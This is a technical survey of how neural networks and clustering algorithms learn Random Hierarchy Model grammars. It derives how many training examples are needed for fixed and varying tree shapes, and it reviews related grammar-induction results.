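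Each level has $v^s$ possible tuples. The experimenter assigns $m$ of them at random to each symbol in the level above, never giving the same tuple to two symbols, which requires $mv \le v^s$. The fraction of possible tuples that are rules is $f = mv/v^s$. Because the boundaries are fixed and no two symbols share a tuple, there is no local or global ambiguity.

A tree has $(d-1)/(s-1)$ symbols to expand, with $m$ choices for each, so every class contains $m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ strings. With $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=4$, the strings have 16 tokens and each tree has 15 expansions, which gives about 1.07 billion strings per class.

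### Grouping tuples by their labels

A small RHM with three classes shows how labels can reveal hidden symbols. It has $L=2$, $s=2$ and $m=v=3$:

$$1 \to AA,\ AB,\ BC \qquad 2 \to BA,\ CB,\ CC \qquad 3 \to AC,\ BB,\ CA$$
$$A \to ab,\ bc,\ ca \qquad B \to aa,\ bb,\ cc \qquad C \to ac,\ ba,\ cb$$

The grammar generates all 81 strings of four tokens. A learner sees strings with their labels, such as $abcc$ with label 1, but not the symbols $A$, $B$ and $C$. It can still count how often each opening pair of tokens occurs with each label.

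| Opening pair | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab, bc, ca | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| aa, bb, cc | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| ac, ba, cb | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The nine pairs fall into three groups, one produced by each of $A$, $B$ and $C$. Pairs with the same parent must have the same label frequencies. Once $A$ is in place, for example, the choice between $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$ affects nothing else in the tree. Cagnetta and colleagues call tuples with the same parent synonyms.

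The learner can now replace each pair with a symbol for its group. The string $abcc$ becomes $AB$, and the learner has only nine such strings to match with labels. In a deeper grammar, the learner would group pairs of the new symbols in the same way. Each round divides the length of the string by $s$, and after $L$ rounds only the label is left.

In this grammar, the second pair of tokens alone carries no information about the label, because each of $A$, $B$ and $C$ appears in second place equally often in all three classes. The learner has to find the groups at the start of the string and reuse them later in the string. Weight sharing lets a convolutional filter do this automatically.

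### Signal and sampling noise

The frequencies in the table are exact only for a learner that has seen every string. In a smaller sample they vary by chance, so synonyms can look different. A learner can group synonyms when the real differences between groups, which Cagnetta and colleagues call the signal, are larger than this sampling noise.

To estimate the signal, take one class and one tuple position at the bottom of the tree. The grammar makes $L$ choices among $m$ rules on the way down from the label to that position, so there are $m^L$ routes. They lead to $mv$ different tuples, which means that an average tuple lies at the end of $m^L/(mv)$ routes. Because the rules are random, the actual number differs from tuple to tuple. If the routes were independent, the typical deviation would be the square root of the average, so relative to the average it would be

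$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The noise follows from the same reasoning applied to the training set. Among $P$ training strings, about $P/(n_c m v)$ belong to a given class and have a given tuple in a given position. This count also varies by about its square root, so

$$\text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The two are equal when

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L,$$

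or $m^L$ examples per class. The vocabulary size $v$ cancels out, because a larger vocabulary spreads both the routes and the training strings over more tuples. The routes are not really independent, but a full calculation by Cagnetta and colleagues gives the same result when $m$ and $n_c$ are large.

For the grammar with 16 tokens, suppose that $v$ and $n_c$ are also 4. Then 256 routes lead to 16 possible pairs, an average of 16 routes per pair with a typical deviation of 4, so the signal is about 25 per cent. A training set of 1,024 strings contains 256 from each class, so a given pair appears in a given position about 16 times per class, and the noise is also about 25 per cent.

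Since $d = s^L$, the law can also be written as $P^*/n_c \approx d^{\ln m/\ln s}$, a power of the string length. With $m=4$ and $s=2$ the exponent is 2, so doubling the string length quadruples the number of examples needed per class. The bottom level determines the total because grouping there takes the most examples. Each level up has one fewer rule between it and the label, which reduces the number of examples needed for grouping by a factor of $m$.

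Gradient descent can do this counting without an explicit instruction to count. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that sees only the first tuple of each string, with a separate input for every possible tuple and fixed random weights $a_{h,\alpha}$ from hidden unit $h$ to label $\alpha$. After one training step, the response of unit $h$ to tuple $\mu$ changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{\alpha} a_{h,\alpha}\,\frac{1}{P}\left(N(\mu;\alpha) - \frac{N(\mu)}{n_c}\right),$$

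where $N(\mu;\alpha)$ is the number of training strings that begin with $\mu$ and have label $\alpha$, and $N(\mu)$ is the total for all labels. The bracket measures how far the tuple's label counts depart from an even spread. Synonyms have the same expected counts, so with enough data the unit comes to respond to them in the same way.

Weight sharing does not reduce the number of training examples needed in this calculation, because averaging the counts over all positions reduces the signal by the same factor as the noise. A learner can lower the number to about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ by comparing the whole list of label counts for two tuples. Cagnetta and colleagues reached this figure in experiments that alternated single gradient steps with a clustering algorithm. They left open whether ordinary training can match it.

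### Experiments with deep and shallow networks

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers, whose filters covered exactly one tuple at a time. They defined $P^*$ as the size of the smallest training set that brought the test error below a tenth of the error from random guessing. Across grammars with different $m$, $v$, $n_c$ and $L$, the measured $P^*$ closely followed $n_c m^L$ and did not depend on $v$.

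These filters have the shape of the tree built in. Deep fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below, can learn the tree without matching filters, but they needed more data. In grammars with $s=2$, they needed roughly $2^L$ times as much, where $2^L$ is the length of the string. For the 16-token grammar, this would mean about 16,000 examples instead of 1,000.

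Networks with only two layers did much worse. On strings of four tokens, the number of training examples they needed to reduce the error to 70 per cent of the guessing level was proportional to the total number of strings in the language, $n_c m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$, which grows exponentially with string length. If this also holds for longer strings, the comparison for the 16-token grammar is as follows.

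| | Per class | All four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, $n_c m^L$ in total | 256 | 1,024 |
| All strings, of which a shallow network needs a fixed share | 1.07 billion | 4.3 billion |

The last figure equals $4^{16}$, or $m^{s^L}$, which is how theorists usually write the requirement for shallow networks. It is extrapolated from measurements that cover only four-token strings.

Depth is not enough either. In the lazy regime, a very wide network fits the training data while its hidden features barely change. Cagnetta and colleagues tested deep convolutional networks in this regime, again with filters that matched the tree. At first their error fell as ordinary networks' did, because they too could use correlations between tuples and labels. But the lazy networks could not build new symbols out of the groups, and their error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained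 nearly every string.

To check whether the successful networks grouped synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced the tuples in a string with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to how much they differ between two unrelated strings. In the second layer, this sensitivity dropped sharply as the training set grew. When they divided the training set size by $n_c m^L$, the curves for different grammars coincided. The network therefore begins to treat synonyms alike at the same training set size at which it begins to classify new strings correctly.

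### Grammars without usable correlations

The $m^L$ law depends on correlations between single tuples and the label, which some grammars lack. Suppose two classes have the rules $1 \to AB, BA$ and $2 \to AA, BB$. Each symbol is equally common in both positions of both classes, so knowing one symbol gives no information about the label. There are six ways to assign two of these four pairs to each class, and two of them have this property. If the rules at every level follow the same pattern, root classification becomes the parity task.

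Cagnetta and colleagues built larger grammars of this kind, choosing the rules so that every tuple, at every level and in every position, was equally likely in all classes. The trees had the same shape as before, and the convolutional networks had the right depth and filters. Yet the networks' error on new strings stayed close to chance, especially with more than two symbols per level, even after they had trained on more than 90 per cent of the language.

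A network of this design could represent the solution with one layer for each level of rules, so the failure comes from training. Gradient descent can fail to learn a grammar even when it is context-free, unambiguous and small enough to fit in the network. Success on ordinary RHMs is therefore evidence that networks can learn trees whose structure is detectable in local statistics, a narrower ability than learning context-free grammars in general.

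### From clustering algorithms to a proof

The idea that hierarchical data favour deep learners predates the RHM. In *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models*, Mossel (2016) proved a version of it for a tree whose leaves are whole examples, as in a family tree of species, rather than parts of one string. Every node carries a sequence of letters. A child copies each letter from its parent with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise receives a random one. Labels belong to whole branches, and the learner sees all the sequences at the leaves but only some of their labels.

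Mossel's deep algorithm estimates the sequences of the ancestors level by level, rebuilds the tree from them, and extends the known labels along its branches. Mossel defines a shallow algorithm as one that uses only simple statistics of the labelled examples, such as how often each letter occurs in each position. If every node has $b$ children and the alphabet is large enough, the deep algorithm succeeds when $\lambda$ is somewhat above $1/b$, while shallow ones do barely better than chance when $\lambda$ is below $1/\sqrt{b}$. With 100 children per node, only the deep algorithm works when $\lambda$ is between about 0.01 and 0.1. Mossel did not analyse neural networks trained by gradient descent, and left open whether they would do as well as the deep algorithm.

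Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018), in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, came closer to ordinary training. They assumed that images arise level by level, with each symbol in a coarse image producing a patch of a finer one. Their algorithm clusters the patches, trains a two-layer network to predict the label from the clusters, discards the top layer and repeats these steps on the output. They proved that the gradient step moves patches with the same parent close together and pushes the others apart, as the next round of clustering requires.

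The proof requires strong assumptions. No two symbols may share a patch, and the average positions of the symbols in labelled images must be linearly independent. The proof also takes the gradient from the full distribution instead of a finite sample, so the analysis of training gives no equivalent of the $m^L$ law. These assumptions do not hold on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but the algorithm still classified 73.4 per cent of test images correctly, against 75.9 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network. Accuracy fell to 58.6 per cent when Malach and Shalev-Shwartz replaced the trained step with a random projection.

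Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn RHMs from about $m^L$ examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. They train the network one layer at a time, starting with the layer next to the tokens:

1. The layer receives only the first tuple at its level and learns to predict the label from it. This is a regression problem with a single best solution, which gradient descent finds.
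2. For each tuple, the trained layer outputs approximately the probability of every label given that tuple. In the three-class example, it would output one row of the table of label frequencies.
3. A fixed nonlinear function, built from random sines and cosines, maps similar outputs to nearly the same vector and different outputs to nearly perpendicular ones. It takes the place of a clustering algorithm.
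4. The result serves as the input to the next layer, which goes through the same steps with new training examples.

Ren and colleagues show that small errors in the first layer of such a scheme need not grow from one layer to the next, because the accuracy a layer needs from the one before it depends only logarithmically on the accuracy it must deliver. The number of examples needed for a layer falls by a factor of $m$ at each step towards the root, so the first layer accounts for most of the total.

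They assume that the designer knows $s$ and has lined up the filters with the tuples, which would be impossible if some rules had two children and others three. They also assume that every symbol has the same number of equally likely rules, that no two symbols share a tuple, and that no permitted tuple is too rare at the start of a level. Finally, at $l$ levels of rules below the root, the label probabilities of tuples with different parents must differ by at least order $m^{-l/2}$, which rules out the grammars without correlations. Ren and colleagues verify this last condition for random rules when $m$, $v$ and $s$ all grow roughly as the logarithm of string length, provided the first symbols of the tuples are evenly distributed.

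The theorem does not cover the usual practice of training all layers at once, although the earlier experiments suggest that this needs a similar amount of data. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more data remains a conjecture.

### Learning from one's own latents

A learner can also find correlations without labels, by hiding some of the tokens and predicting them from the rest of the string, much as language models learn from unlabelled text. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares this with a third kind of training, in which a network predicts its own internal representations (latents) of the hidden part.

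They compare the tasks by counting the rules between a tuple and the learner's target. Each rule on this path that the learner has not yet worked out weakens the correlation between the tuple and the target, and multiplies the number of examples needed by $m$. If the target is the label, the path from the bottom of the tree has $L$ rules, which gives the $m^L$ law. If the target is a token in a neighbouring tuple, the path at first has three rules: one that produced the tuple, one that produced its parent together with the neighbour's parent, and one that produced the neighbouring tuple. Recovering the lowest hidden symbols therefore takes about $v m^3$ strings.

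A learner that predicts tokens needs more strings for each higher level of the tree, because its targets stay at the bottom and the path to them grows by one rule per level. It needs about $v m^{L+1}$ strings to recover every level below the root, although convolutional networks and transformers improve at different rates as the data increase. A learner that predicts its own latents avoids the longer paths. Once it has grouped the token tuples, it predicts the group of a neighbouring tuple instead of a token, so the path is again three rules long. It still needs about $v m^3$ strings, however deep the tree is.

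For a grammar with $v = n_c = 16$ and $m = 8$, the three formulas give the following numbers of strings, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target of prediction | $L=2$ | $L=4$ | $L=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1,024 | 65,536 | 268 million |
| Tokens | 8,192 | 524,288 | 2.1 billion |
| Own latents | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Korchinski and colleagues prove the bound for an algorithm that estimates, for every tuple, how often each symbol occurs in a neighbouring tuple. The algorithm clusters the tuples by these frequencies, replaces each tuple with its cluster label and repeats the process one level up. They assume that all permitted tuples are about equally common and that different parents have clearly different surroundings. The algorithm recovers everything except the root, because unlabelled strings contain no information about which top-level tuples belong to the same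 class. Learning these classes requires roughly another $vm$ labelled examples.

The bound also contains a factor of $1/(1-f)$, which grows without limit as $f$ approaches 1. In the three-class grammar and the 16-token grammar above, $f$ is exactly 1 and all strings are equally likely. Different parts of a string are then statistically independent, so a learner can infer the tree only from the labels.

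Korchinski and colleagues also found the $m^3$ scaling in neural networks. They built a stack of small modules that each predict neighbouring symbols and cluster the predictions, and trained the whole stack by gradient descent. The number of strings it needed grew as $m^{2.9}$, with an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4 in the exponent, and did not change with $L$ between 3 and 7.

They then tested data2vec, an existing method not designed for grammars. One network, the student, receives a string with 15 per cent of its tokens masked and predicts the internal activations of a second network, the teacher, which receives the whole string and whose weights are a running average of the student's. On grammars with $L=4$, the number of strings needed for good root classification grew as $m$ to the power 2.8, again with an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4. For transformers of the same size that predicted masked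 tokens, the number followed the much steeper $v m^{L+1}$ law, which is $v m^5$ at this depth.

Their explanation is that the student learns one level of hidden symbols, the teacher absorbs it through the running average, and the student's targets then contain that level, which makes the next one easier to find. This argument, which is not a full proof, assumes that the teacher's activations contain the learned symbols in a simple linear form, which Korchinski and colleagues checked numerically, and that gradient descent picks up any correlation that stands out from the noise.

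## How token statistics reveal trees of varying shape

The Random Hierarchy Model has a fixed tree shape, so units begin at the same positions in every string, unlike in sentences and programs. Parley and colleagues extended the theory to grammars in which some rules produce two children and others three, so the learner has to find the boundaries as well as the hidden symbols.

### Rules with two or three children

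The varying-tree RHM has $L$ levels of rules and $v$ symbols at every level, including $v$ root labels. Each symbol above the tokens has $m_2$ binary rules and $m_3$ ternary ones. To expand a symbol, the experimenter chooses a binary rule with probability $p_2$ or a ternary one with probability $p_3 = 1-p_2$, and all rules of the chosen kind are equally likely. The rules are random, except that no two parents share a pair or a triple. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because, as Cagnetta and colleagues point out, completely random rules would typically make the tokens almost independent of one another, leaving hardly any trace of the tree in the strings.

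If a fraction $f$ of all possible pairs and triples are used in rules, each symbol has $m_2 = fv$ binary rules and $m_3 = fv^2$ ternary rules. With $v=16$ and $f=1/4$, that is 4 binary and 64 ternary rules per symbol.

Sentences have between $2^L$ and $3^L$ tokens. If binary and ternary rules are equally likely, a typical sentence has about $2.5^L$ tokens, or 16 for $L=3$. The number of possible trees grows much faster. At $L=6$, a typical sentence has 244 tokens, and about $10^{38}$ tree shapes give a sentence of that length. All branches of a tree still have the same depth, so the model has no recursion.

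The variable shape creates two problems for a learner. First, the learner doesn't know where spans begin and end. In a long sentence with equally many binary and ternary rules, about a fifth of adjacent token pairs are the two children of a binary rule. Another two fifths are neighboring children of a ternary rule, and the remaining two fifths cross a boundary between units.

The other problem is that rules overlap. If $abc$ is the right-hand side of a ternary rule, $ab$ and $bc$ each have probability $f$ of being the right-hand side of a binary rule. At $f=1/4$, about 44 per cent of ternary rules contain the right-hand side of at least one binary rule.

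### Pairs first, then triples

Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that recovers the rules from sentences and their root labels. It groups strings by their correlation with the label, as in the fixed-tree theory, but it measures these correlations across the whole sentence. Let $n_{ab}$ be the fraction of adjacent token pairs in a sentence that are $ab$. The covariance of this pair with label $y$ is

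$$C_2(ab, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[n_{ab}\,\mathbf{1}\{Y=y\}\big] - \mathbb{E}[n_{ab}]\;\Pr(Y=y).$$

It is positive if $ab$ is more common than average in sentences with label $y$, and negative if it is less common. Each pair thus has a vector of $v$ covariances, one for each label. The algorithm computes a similar vector for each triple and then works upwards from the tokens:

1. It keeps the pairs whose vectors are long enough to stand out and sorts them by direction into $v$ groups. Each group contains the binary rules of one hidden symbol.
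2. It removes the contribution of pairs from the vector of each triple. If what remains points in the direction of one of the groups, the triple becomes a ternary rule of that hidden symbol.
3. It applies the new rules to every stretch of every sentence and marks each hidden symbol that could have produced the stretch.
4. It measures the covariance between the label and adjacent pairs and triples of these candidate symbols, and repeats the process one level up.

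At the top level, the algorithm considers only pairs and triples of candidates that together fill the whole sentence. The pairs and triples that covary with a label are the rules for that label.

The first step works because, when a binary rule can produce a pair of tokens, that rule accounts for most of the pair's correlation with the label. Suppose that $P \to ab$ is a rule. Whenever $P$ produces $ab$, the pair carries the correlation between $P$ and the label. The pair also occurs inside triples such as $abc$ and $abd$, but these triples have many different parents, whose correlations with the label mostly cancel out. The squared length of their contribution is about $f/v$ times that of the binary rule, or 1/64 for $v=16$ and $f=1/4$. Pairs that straddle a boundary contribute even less, because at least one more random rule choice separates the two tokens.

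Pairs with the same parent have vectors that point in the same direction. Pairs with different parents have vectors that are nearly perpendicular when $v$ is large, with a cosine of order $1/\sqrt{v}$. The algorithm can therefore sort pairs by the direction of their vectors.

Triples are harder because the false signal is as strong as the true one. A ternary rule $R \to abc$ gives the triple a signal proportional to $1/m_3$. But the triple also occurs when $P$ produces $ab$ and the next unit happens to begin with $c$. The signal of the pair is proportional to $1/m_2$, and the next token is $c$ about once in $v$ cases, so the false signal is proportional to $1/(m_2 v)$. Since $m_2 v = fv^2 = m_3$, the two are of the same size. The algorithm therefore computes

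$$w_{abc} = C_3(abc) - \tfrac{1}{v}\,C_2(ab) - \tfrac{1}{v}\,C_2(bc),$$

where each term is a vector over the labels. A further false contribution of similar length survives the subtraction, but its direction is almost unrelated to those of the groups. The algorithm therefore tests how well $w_{abc}$ lines up with a group instead of how long it is. Matching triples to existing groups also settles which binary and ternary rules belong to the same hidden symbol.

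Parley and colleagues illustrated the effect of the subtraction using 8 million sentences from a two-level grammar with $v=16$ and $f=1/4$. Before the subtraction, ternary rules that overlapped with a binary rule did not form clusters. Afterwards, the clusters were clearly separated.

### Why false candidates do little harm

Even with the correct rules, the third step produces many false candidates, because a stretch of tokens that is not a unit still fits some rule with probability about $f$. For example, a sentence of 16 tokens made up of two pairs and four triples has 29 stretches of two or three tokens, of which 6 are real units. At $f=1/4$, about 6 of the other 23 will fit a rule by chance, so there are about as many false candidates as real ones.

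The algorithm relies on false candidates having no consistent origin, rather than trying to identify them. When two adjacent candidates $A$ and $B$ are real and form a binary rule, they always have the same parent, so every occurrence adds to the same signal. A false occurrence of $AB$ comes from other hidden symbols whose tokens happen to look like $AB$. There are about $v^2$ pairs of such symbols, and each produces a suitable string with a probability of order $1/v^2$. Their correlations with the label point in nearly perpendicular directions, so their sum is small compared with the true signal.

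Parley and colleagues prove that the false contribution vanishes relative to the true one as $v$ grows. The bound in their proof shrinks slowly, as $v^{-1/4}$, so going from 16 symbols to 256 only halves it. The proof therefore gives little information about how much false candidates matter for small vocabularies.

### How many sentences the algorithm needs

As in the fixed-tree theory, the algorithm can detect a rule once its signal exceeds the sampling noise. The ternary rules at the bottom of the tree are the hardest to detect. There are $vm_3$ of them, so each triple has a frequency of about $1/(vm_3)$. With $P$ training sentences, this gives

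$$\text{noise}^2 \approx \frac{1}{v\,m_3\,P}.$$

If the label were the triple's direct parent, the signal would have length about $1/(vm_3)$. Each level of rules between the parent and the label weakens the signal. A binary step divides the squared signal by $m_2$, just as a step in the fixed tree divides it by $m$, while a ternary step divides it by the much larger $m_3$. When $v$ is large, almost all of the remaining signal therefore comes through binary steps.

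The algorithm averages over all positions and cannot separate the binary steps from the rest. Binary steps make up a share $p_2$ of the average, which multiplies the squared signal by $p_2^2$. The average also mixes first and second children, whose correlations are independent, and this halves the squared signal again. Each level therefore contributes a factor of $p_2^2/(2m_2)$, and

$$\text{signal}^2 \approx \frac{1}{(v\,m_3)^2}\left(\frac{p_2^2}{2\,m_2}\right)^{L-1}.$$

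Signal and noise are equal when

$$P^* \simeq \left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L} v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}.$$

For $p_2 = 1/2$ the first factor is $8^{L-1}$. With $v=16$ the formula gives the following numbers of sentences, ignoring constants.

| $f$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ | $L=2$ | $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1 | 16 | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 64 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |

A million sentences is a tiny sample of the last grammar, in which each label has about $5 \times 10^{23}$ derivations. Each extra level multiplies the required data by $8m_2$ and the typical sentence length by 2.5. For $m_2=4$, the required data therefore grows steeply but polynomially, as roughly the 3.8th power of sentence length.

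Learning the binary rules takes less data by a factor of $v$, because their formula has $m_2$ in place of $m_3$. When Parley and colleagues ran the algorithm on two-level grammars with $f=1/4$ and increasing $v$, the amount of data needed for each kind of rule grew as predicted.

The formula gives an amount of data sufficient to estimate the covariances, which may be more than necessary. If all rules are binary, the corresponding formula for pairs gives $2^{L-1}\,v\,m_2^L$, which is $2^{L-1}$ times the fixed-tree law for $v$ labels. The extra factor appears because averaging over positions weakens the signal. Averaging also reduces the noise, but the noise bound does not account for this.

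### Ambiguity and the lowest possible loss

A larger $f$ means more rules to learn and more sentences that fit several labels. A sentence of five tokens in a two-level grammar can split as 2-3 or as 3-2. If one of these is the true tree, the other fits only if three rules happen to match, one at the root and two below it. This happens with probability of about $f^3$, which is 1.6 per cent at $f=1/4$ and 51 per cent at $f=0.8$.

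Deeper grammars allow more alternative trees, but each is less likely to fit by chance. A typical tree of depth $L$ has $n = (2.5^L-1)/1.5$ rule applications. The number of tree shapes with the same length grows roughly as $2^n$, and the probability that a given shape fits falls as $f^n$. The expected number of false trees therefore scales as $(2f)^n$, which approaches zero with depth when $f$ is below 1/2 and grows rapidly when $f$ is above 1/2.

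Parley and colleagues consider this only a rough argument, because a false tree can reuse parts of the true one, so it needs fewer coincidences than the estimate assumes. They also used the inside algorithm to compute the remaining uncertainty about the label directly, for grammars of up to six levels. With 16 symbols per level, this uncertainty rises from near zero to a sizeable fraction of its maximum as $f$ increases. The rise is gradual, so they call it a crossover. At intermediate values such as $f=1/4$, local ambiguity is common but global ambiguity is rare.

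In two-level grammars with many symbols, the resulting lower bound on the cross-entropy loss is about 0.006 at $f=1/4$ and 0.34 at $f=0.8$. The bound rises to 0.70 at $f=1$, where every tree shape fits every sentence of the right length. Guessing uniformly among 16 labels gives a loss of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$, so even in the most ambiguous case the sentence rules out most labels.

The floor cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tree shapes, which does not depend on the vocabulary size $v$. The loss from guessing, $\ln v$, grows with $v$. For a fixed depth, global ambiguity therefore matters less as the vocabulary grows, and the crossover eventually disappears.

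### What is proved and what is conjectured

Parley and colleagues prove two main results for a vocabulary that grows without limit while $L$ and $f$ stay fixed. First, given the exact covariances, the algorithm recovers all the rules with high probability over the random choice of grammar. Second, a number of sentences proportional to $P^*$ is enough to bring the error in the estimated covariances below the signal. They do not combine these results into a guarantee for the whole algorithm on a finite sample, where mistakes at one level could affect the candidates at the next. Assuming a fixed $f$ also excludes grammars with $f=1/v$, in which each symbol has just one binary rule whatever the vocabulary size, although the formula can still be applied to them.

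Neural networks are conjectured to follow the same law, meaning that a properly trained network with at least $L$ layers needs about $P^*$ examples for root classification. Experiments with convolutional networks and transformers support the predicted scaling, but there is no proof like the one Ren and colleagues gave for layer-by-layer training on fixed trees.

Two parts of the algorithm have no known equivalent in gradient descent. One subtracts the pair signal from the triples, which Parley and colleagues think a few gradient steps might achieve. The other tracks which candidates are adjacent. The algorithm stores the start and length of every candidate, but an ordinary convolutional network doesn't explicitly record either. Parley and colleagues suggest that the network may not need to, because candidates that are not adjacent correlate only weakly with the label.

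### Earlier work on learning grammars without trees

The older literature is mostly about whether a learner can find a grammar from unlabeled strings alone. *Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars* (2020) cites a classic negative result by E. Mark Gold. In Gold's setting, the learner receives an endless list of grammatical strings and must eventually settle on a correct grammar. No learner can do this for all context-free languages. If it settles on an infinite language after seeing finitely many strings, it will be wrong when those strings are the whole language.

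This obstacle does not arise for the varying-tree RHM. For given $L$ and $v$, there are finitely many such grammars and each generates a finite language, so the open questions are how much data and computation learning requires.

Even the exact distribution over strings does not always determine the rule probabilities of a PCFG. Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012) tested this in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees* by choosing random rule probabilities and computing how small changes in them affect the string distribution. For general PCFGs with binary rules and sentences of three to five words, some changes had no effect. Infinitely many sets of rule probabilities therefore produce the same strings with the same frequencies, and they believe this holds for every sentence length. If a parent chooses its left and right children independently and sentences are long enough, the string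 distribution does determine the rule probabilities, up to finitely many alternatives.

This result does not apply to the varying-tree RHM, which is far from a general PCFG. Most of its possible rules have probability zero, no two parents share a right-hand side, and the learner also receives the root labels.

Hsu and colleagues also proposed a way of dealing with unknown tree shapes, which they call unmixing. A sentence of three words has two binary trees. Statistics on the three words are averages over both trees, and in one of their restricted models these averages take the form

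$$\mu_{1} = \tfrac12(\Psi_1+\Psi_2), \qquad \mu_{2} = \tfrac12(\Psi_2+\Psi_3), \qquad \mu_{3} = \tfrac12(\Psi_1+\Psi_3).$$

From the $\mu$s it observes, the learner can solve for the $\Psi$s, each of which belongs to a single tree shape. For example, $\Psi_2 = \mu_1+\mu_2-\mu_3$. It can then use methods designed for fixed trees. Parley and colleagues' subtraction serves a similar purpose, but it relies on a large vocabulary to make the remaining unwanted terms negligible.

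In practice, the standard method for learning PCFGs is expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts from a guess at the rule probabilities and computes the expected number of times each rule is used, over all possible trees of the training sentences. It then calculates new probabilities from these counts and repeats. *A Tutorial on the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm* describes this as repeated training on a treebank, a collection of sentences with their trees, except that the current grammar supplies the trees. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but EM can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Parley and colleagues cite work by Shay Cohen and Noah Smith that bounds the number of sentences needed if some procedure finds the best fit, but also shows that finding it is NP-hard in general.

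Distributional learning avoids this search by comparing the contexts in which strings occur. *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages* (Clark and Eyraud, 2007) studies languages in which any two strings that share one context share all their contexts. If a learner of such a language sees the sentences $c$ and $acb$, it can conclude that $c$ and $acb$ are interchangeable everywhere. Replacing the $c$ in $acb$ with $acb$ gives $aacbb$, and repeating this step gives every longer string of the form $a^n c b^n$.

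Clark and Eyraud proved that a polynomial-time algorithm based on this idea eventually finds a correct grammar for every substitutable context-free language. English is not substitutable, since "houses" and "buildings" share many contexts but only "houses" can be a verb. The algorithm checks only whether a string occurs in a context, not how often, so it cannot use the frequency differences that the RHM theory depends on.

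A grammar that generates the right strings may still give them the wrong trees. In *Learning Trees from Strings*, Clark (2013) calls recovering the right strings weak learning and recovering the right trees strong learning. The earlier algorithm is only a weak learner. If its first input sentences are $acb$ and $aacbb$, it finds a grammar that gives $aacbb$ every possible binary tree. Clark modified the algorithm to find one standard grammar for each language, and proved that the modified version recovers the trees for a small class of grammars. No algorithm can recover the trees for all context-free grammars, because every non-empty context-free language has infinitely many grammars with different structures.

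Later work extended strong learning to probabilistic grammars. Clark and Fijalkow (2020), in *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs*, gave an algorithm whose estimates converge to the correct rule probabilities as the number of strings grows. Their main condition is that every hidden symbol has an anchor, a token that only that symbol produces directly. They also limit how ambiguous the grammar may be. Their algorithm requires binary branching. Clark (2021), in *Beyond Chomsky normal form*, relaxed this requirement to allow other tree shapes.

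The varying-tree RHM has no anchors, because every rule produces at least two symbols. Its learner has the root labels instead. Since the rules are random, one can calculate how strongly each level correlates with those labels, and from that, how many examples the learner needs. The convergence results for anchored grammars do not give such a number.

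## Experiments on fixed trees: predicting the last token

In the theories so far, the number of examples a learner needs depends mostly on the grammar and the task. In 2025 Cagnetta and colleagues described a task where it also depends on the kind of network. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer to predict the last token of strings from the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), and the convolutional network's loss fell with a steeper power of the number of examples. To find out why, they added a third network with the convolutional network's wiring but not its weight sharing.

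### What the last token depends on

The network receives a string whose last token has been replaced with a dummy token, and outputs a probability for each of the $v$ possible last tokens. It gets no labels. Language models such as GPT-2 train on a broader version of this task, predicting every token from the ones before it.

Take an RHM with $s=2$, $L=4$, $v=16$ and $m=4$. Its strings have 16 tokens, and a quarter of all possible pairs are rules ($f=1/4$). Without any context, token 16 could be any of 16 symbols. Token 15 comes from the same rule and excludes most of them. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, derived the average number $N_j$ of symbols that remain possible for a learner that uses the lowest $j$ levels of rules above the last token:

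$$N_0 = v, \qquad N_j = 1 + (v-1)\,\frac{m N_{j-1} - 1}{v^s - 1}.$$

The 1 counts the true token, which always fits. Another token fits only if the tuple it would complete belongs to a parent that is still possible. There are $N_{j-1}$ such parents, with $m$ tuples each. The fraction is the number of these tuples divided by the number of all tuples, leaving the true tuple out of both counts. In the example, $N_j$ falls from 16 to 4.7, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.3 as the context grows to 1, 3, 7 and 15 tokens. The lowest loss a learner can reach with that much context is at most $\ln N_j$.

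A learner that stored whole contexts would have to see a large share of the 17 billion strings in this language. To predict token 16, a learner that knows the rules needs only token 15 and the hidden symbols that span tokens 13–14, 9–12 and 1–8. These symbols have depth 1, 2 and 3, where depth counts levels above the tokens. Once the learner knows them, the tokens underneath add no information about token 16.

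### Why reusing a rule saves data

The learner can group pairs by their correlations as in root classification, with the last token in place of the label.

Let $k$ be the number of rules on the path through the tree from a tuple to the last token, including the rule that produced the tuple. For large $v$ and $m$,

$$\text{signal}^2 \approx \frac{1-f}{v^3\,m^{k+1}}, \qquad \text{noise}^2 \approx \frac{1}{v^2\,m\,P}.$$

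Each extra rule on the path divides the squared signal by $m$. The factor $1-f$ appears because the correlations vanish when every possible tuple is a rule. The noise depends on how often a given tuple and a given last token occur together, which is about once in $v^2m$ strings. Signal and noise are equal when

$$P \approx \frac{v\,m^{k}}{1-f}.$$

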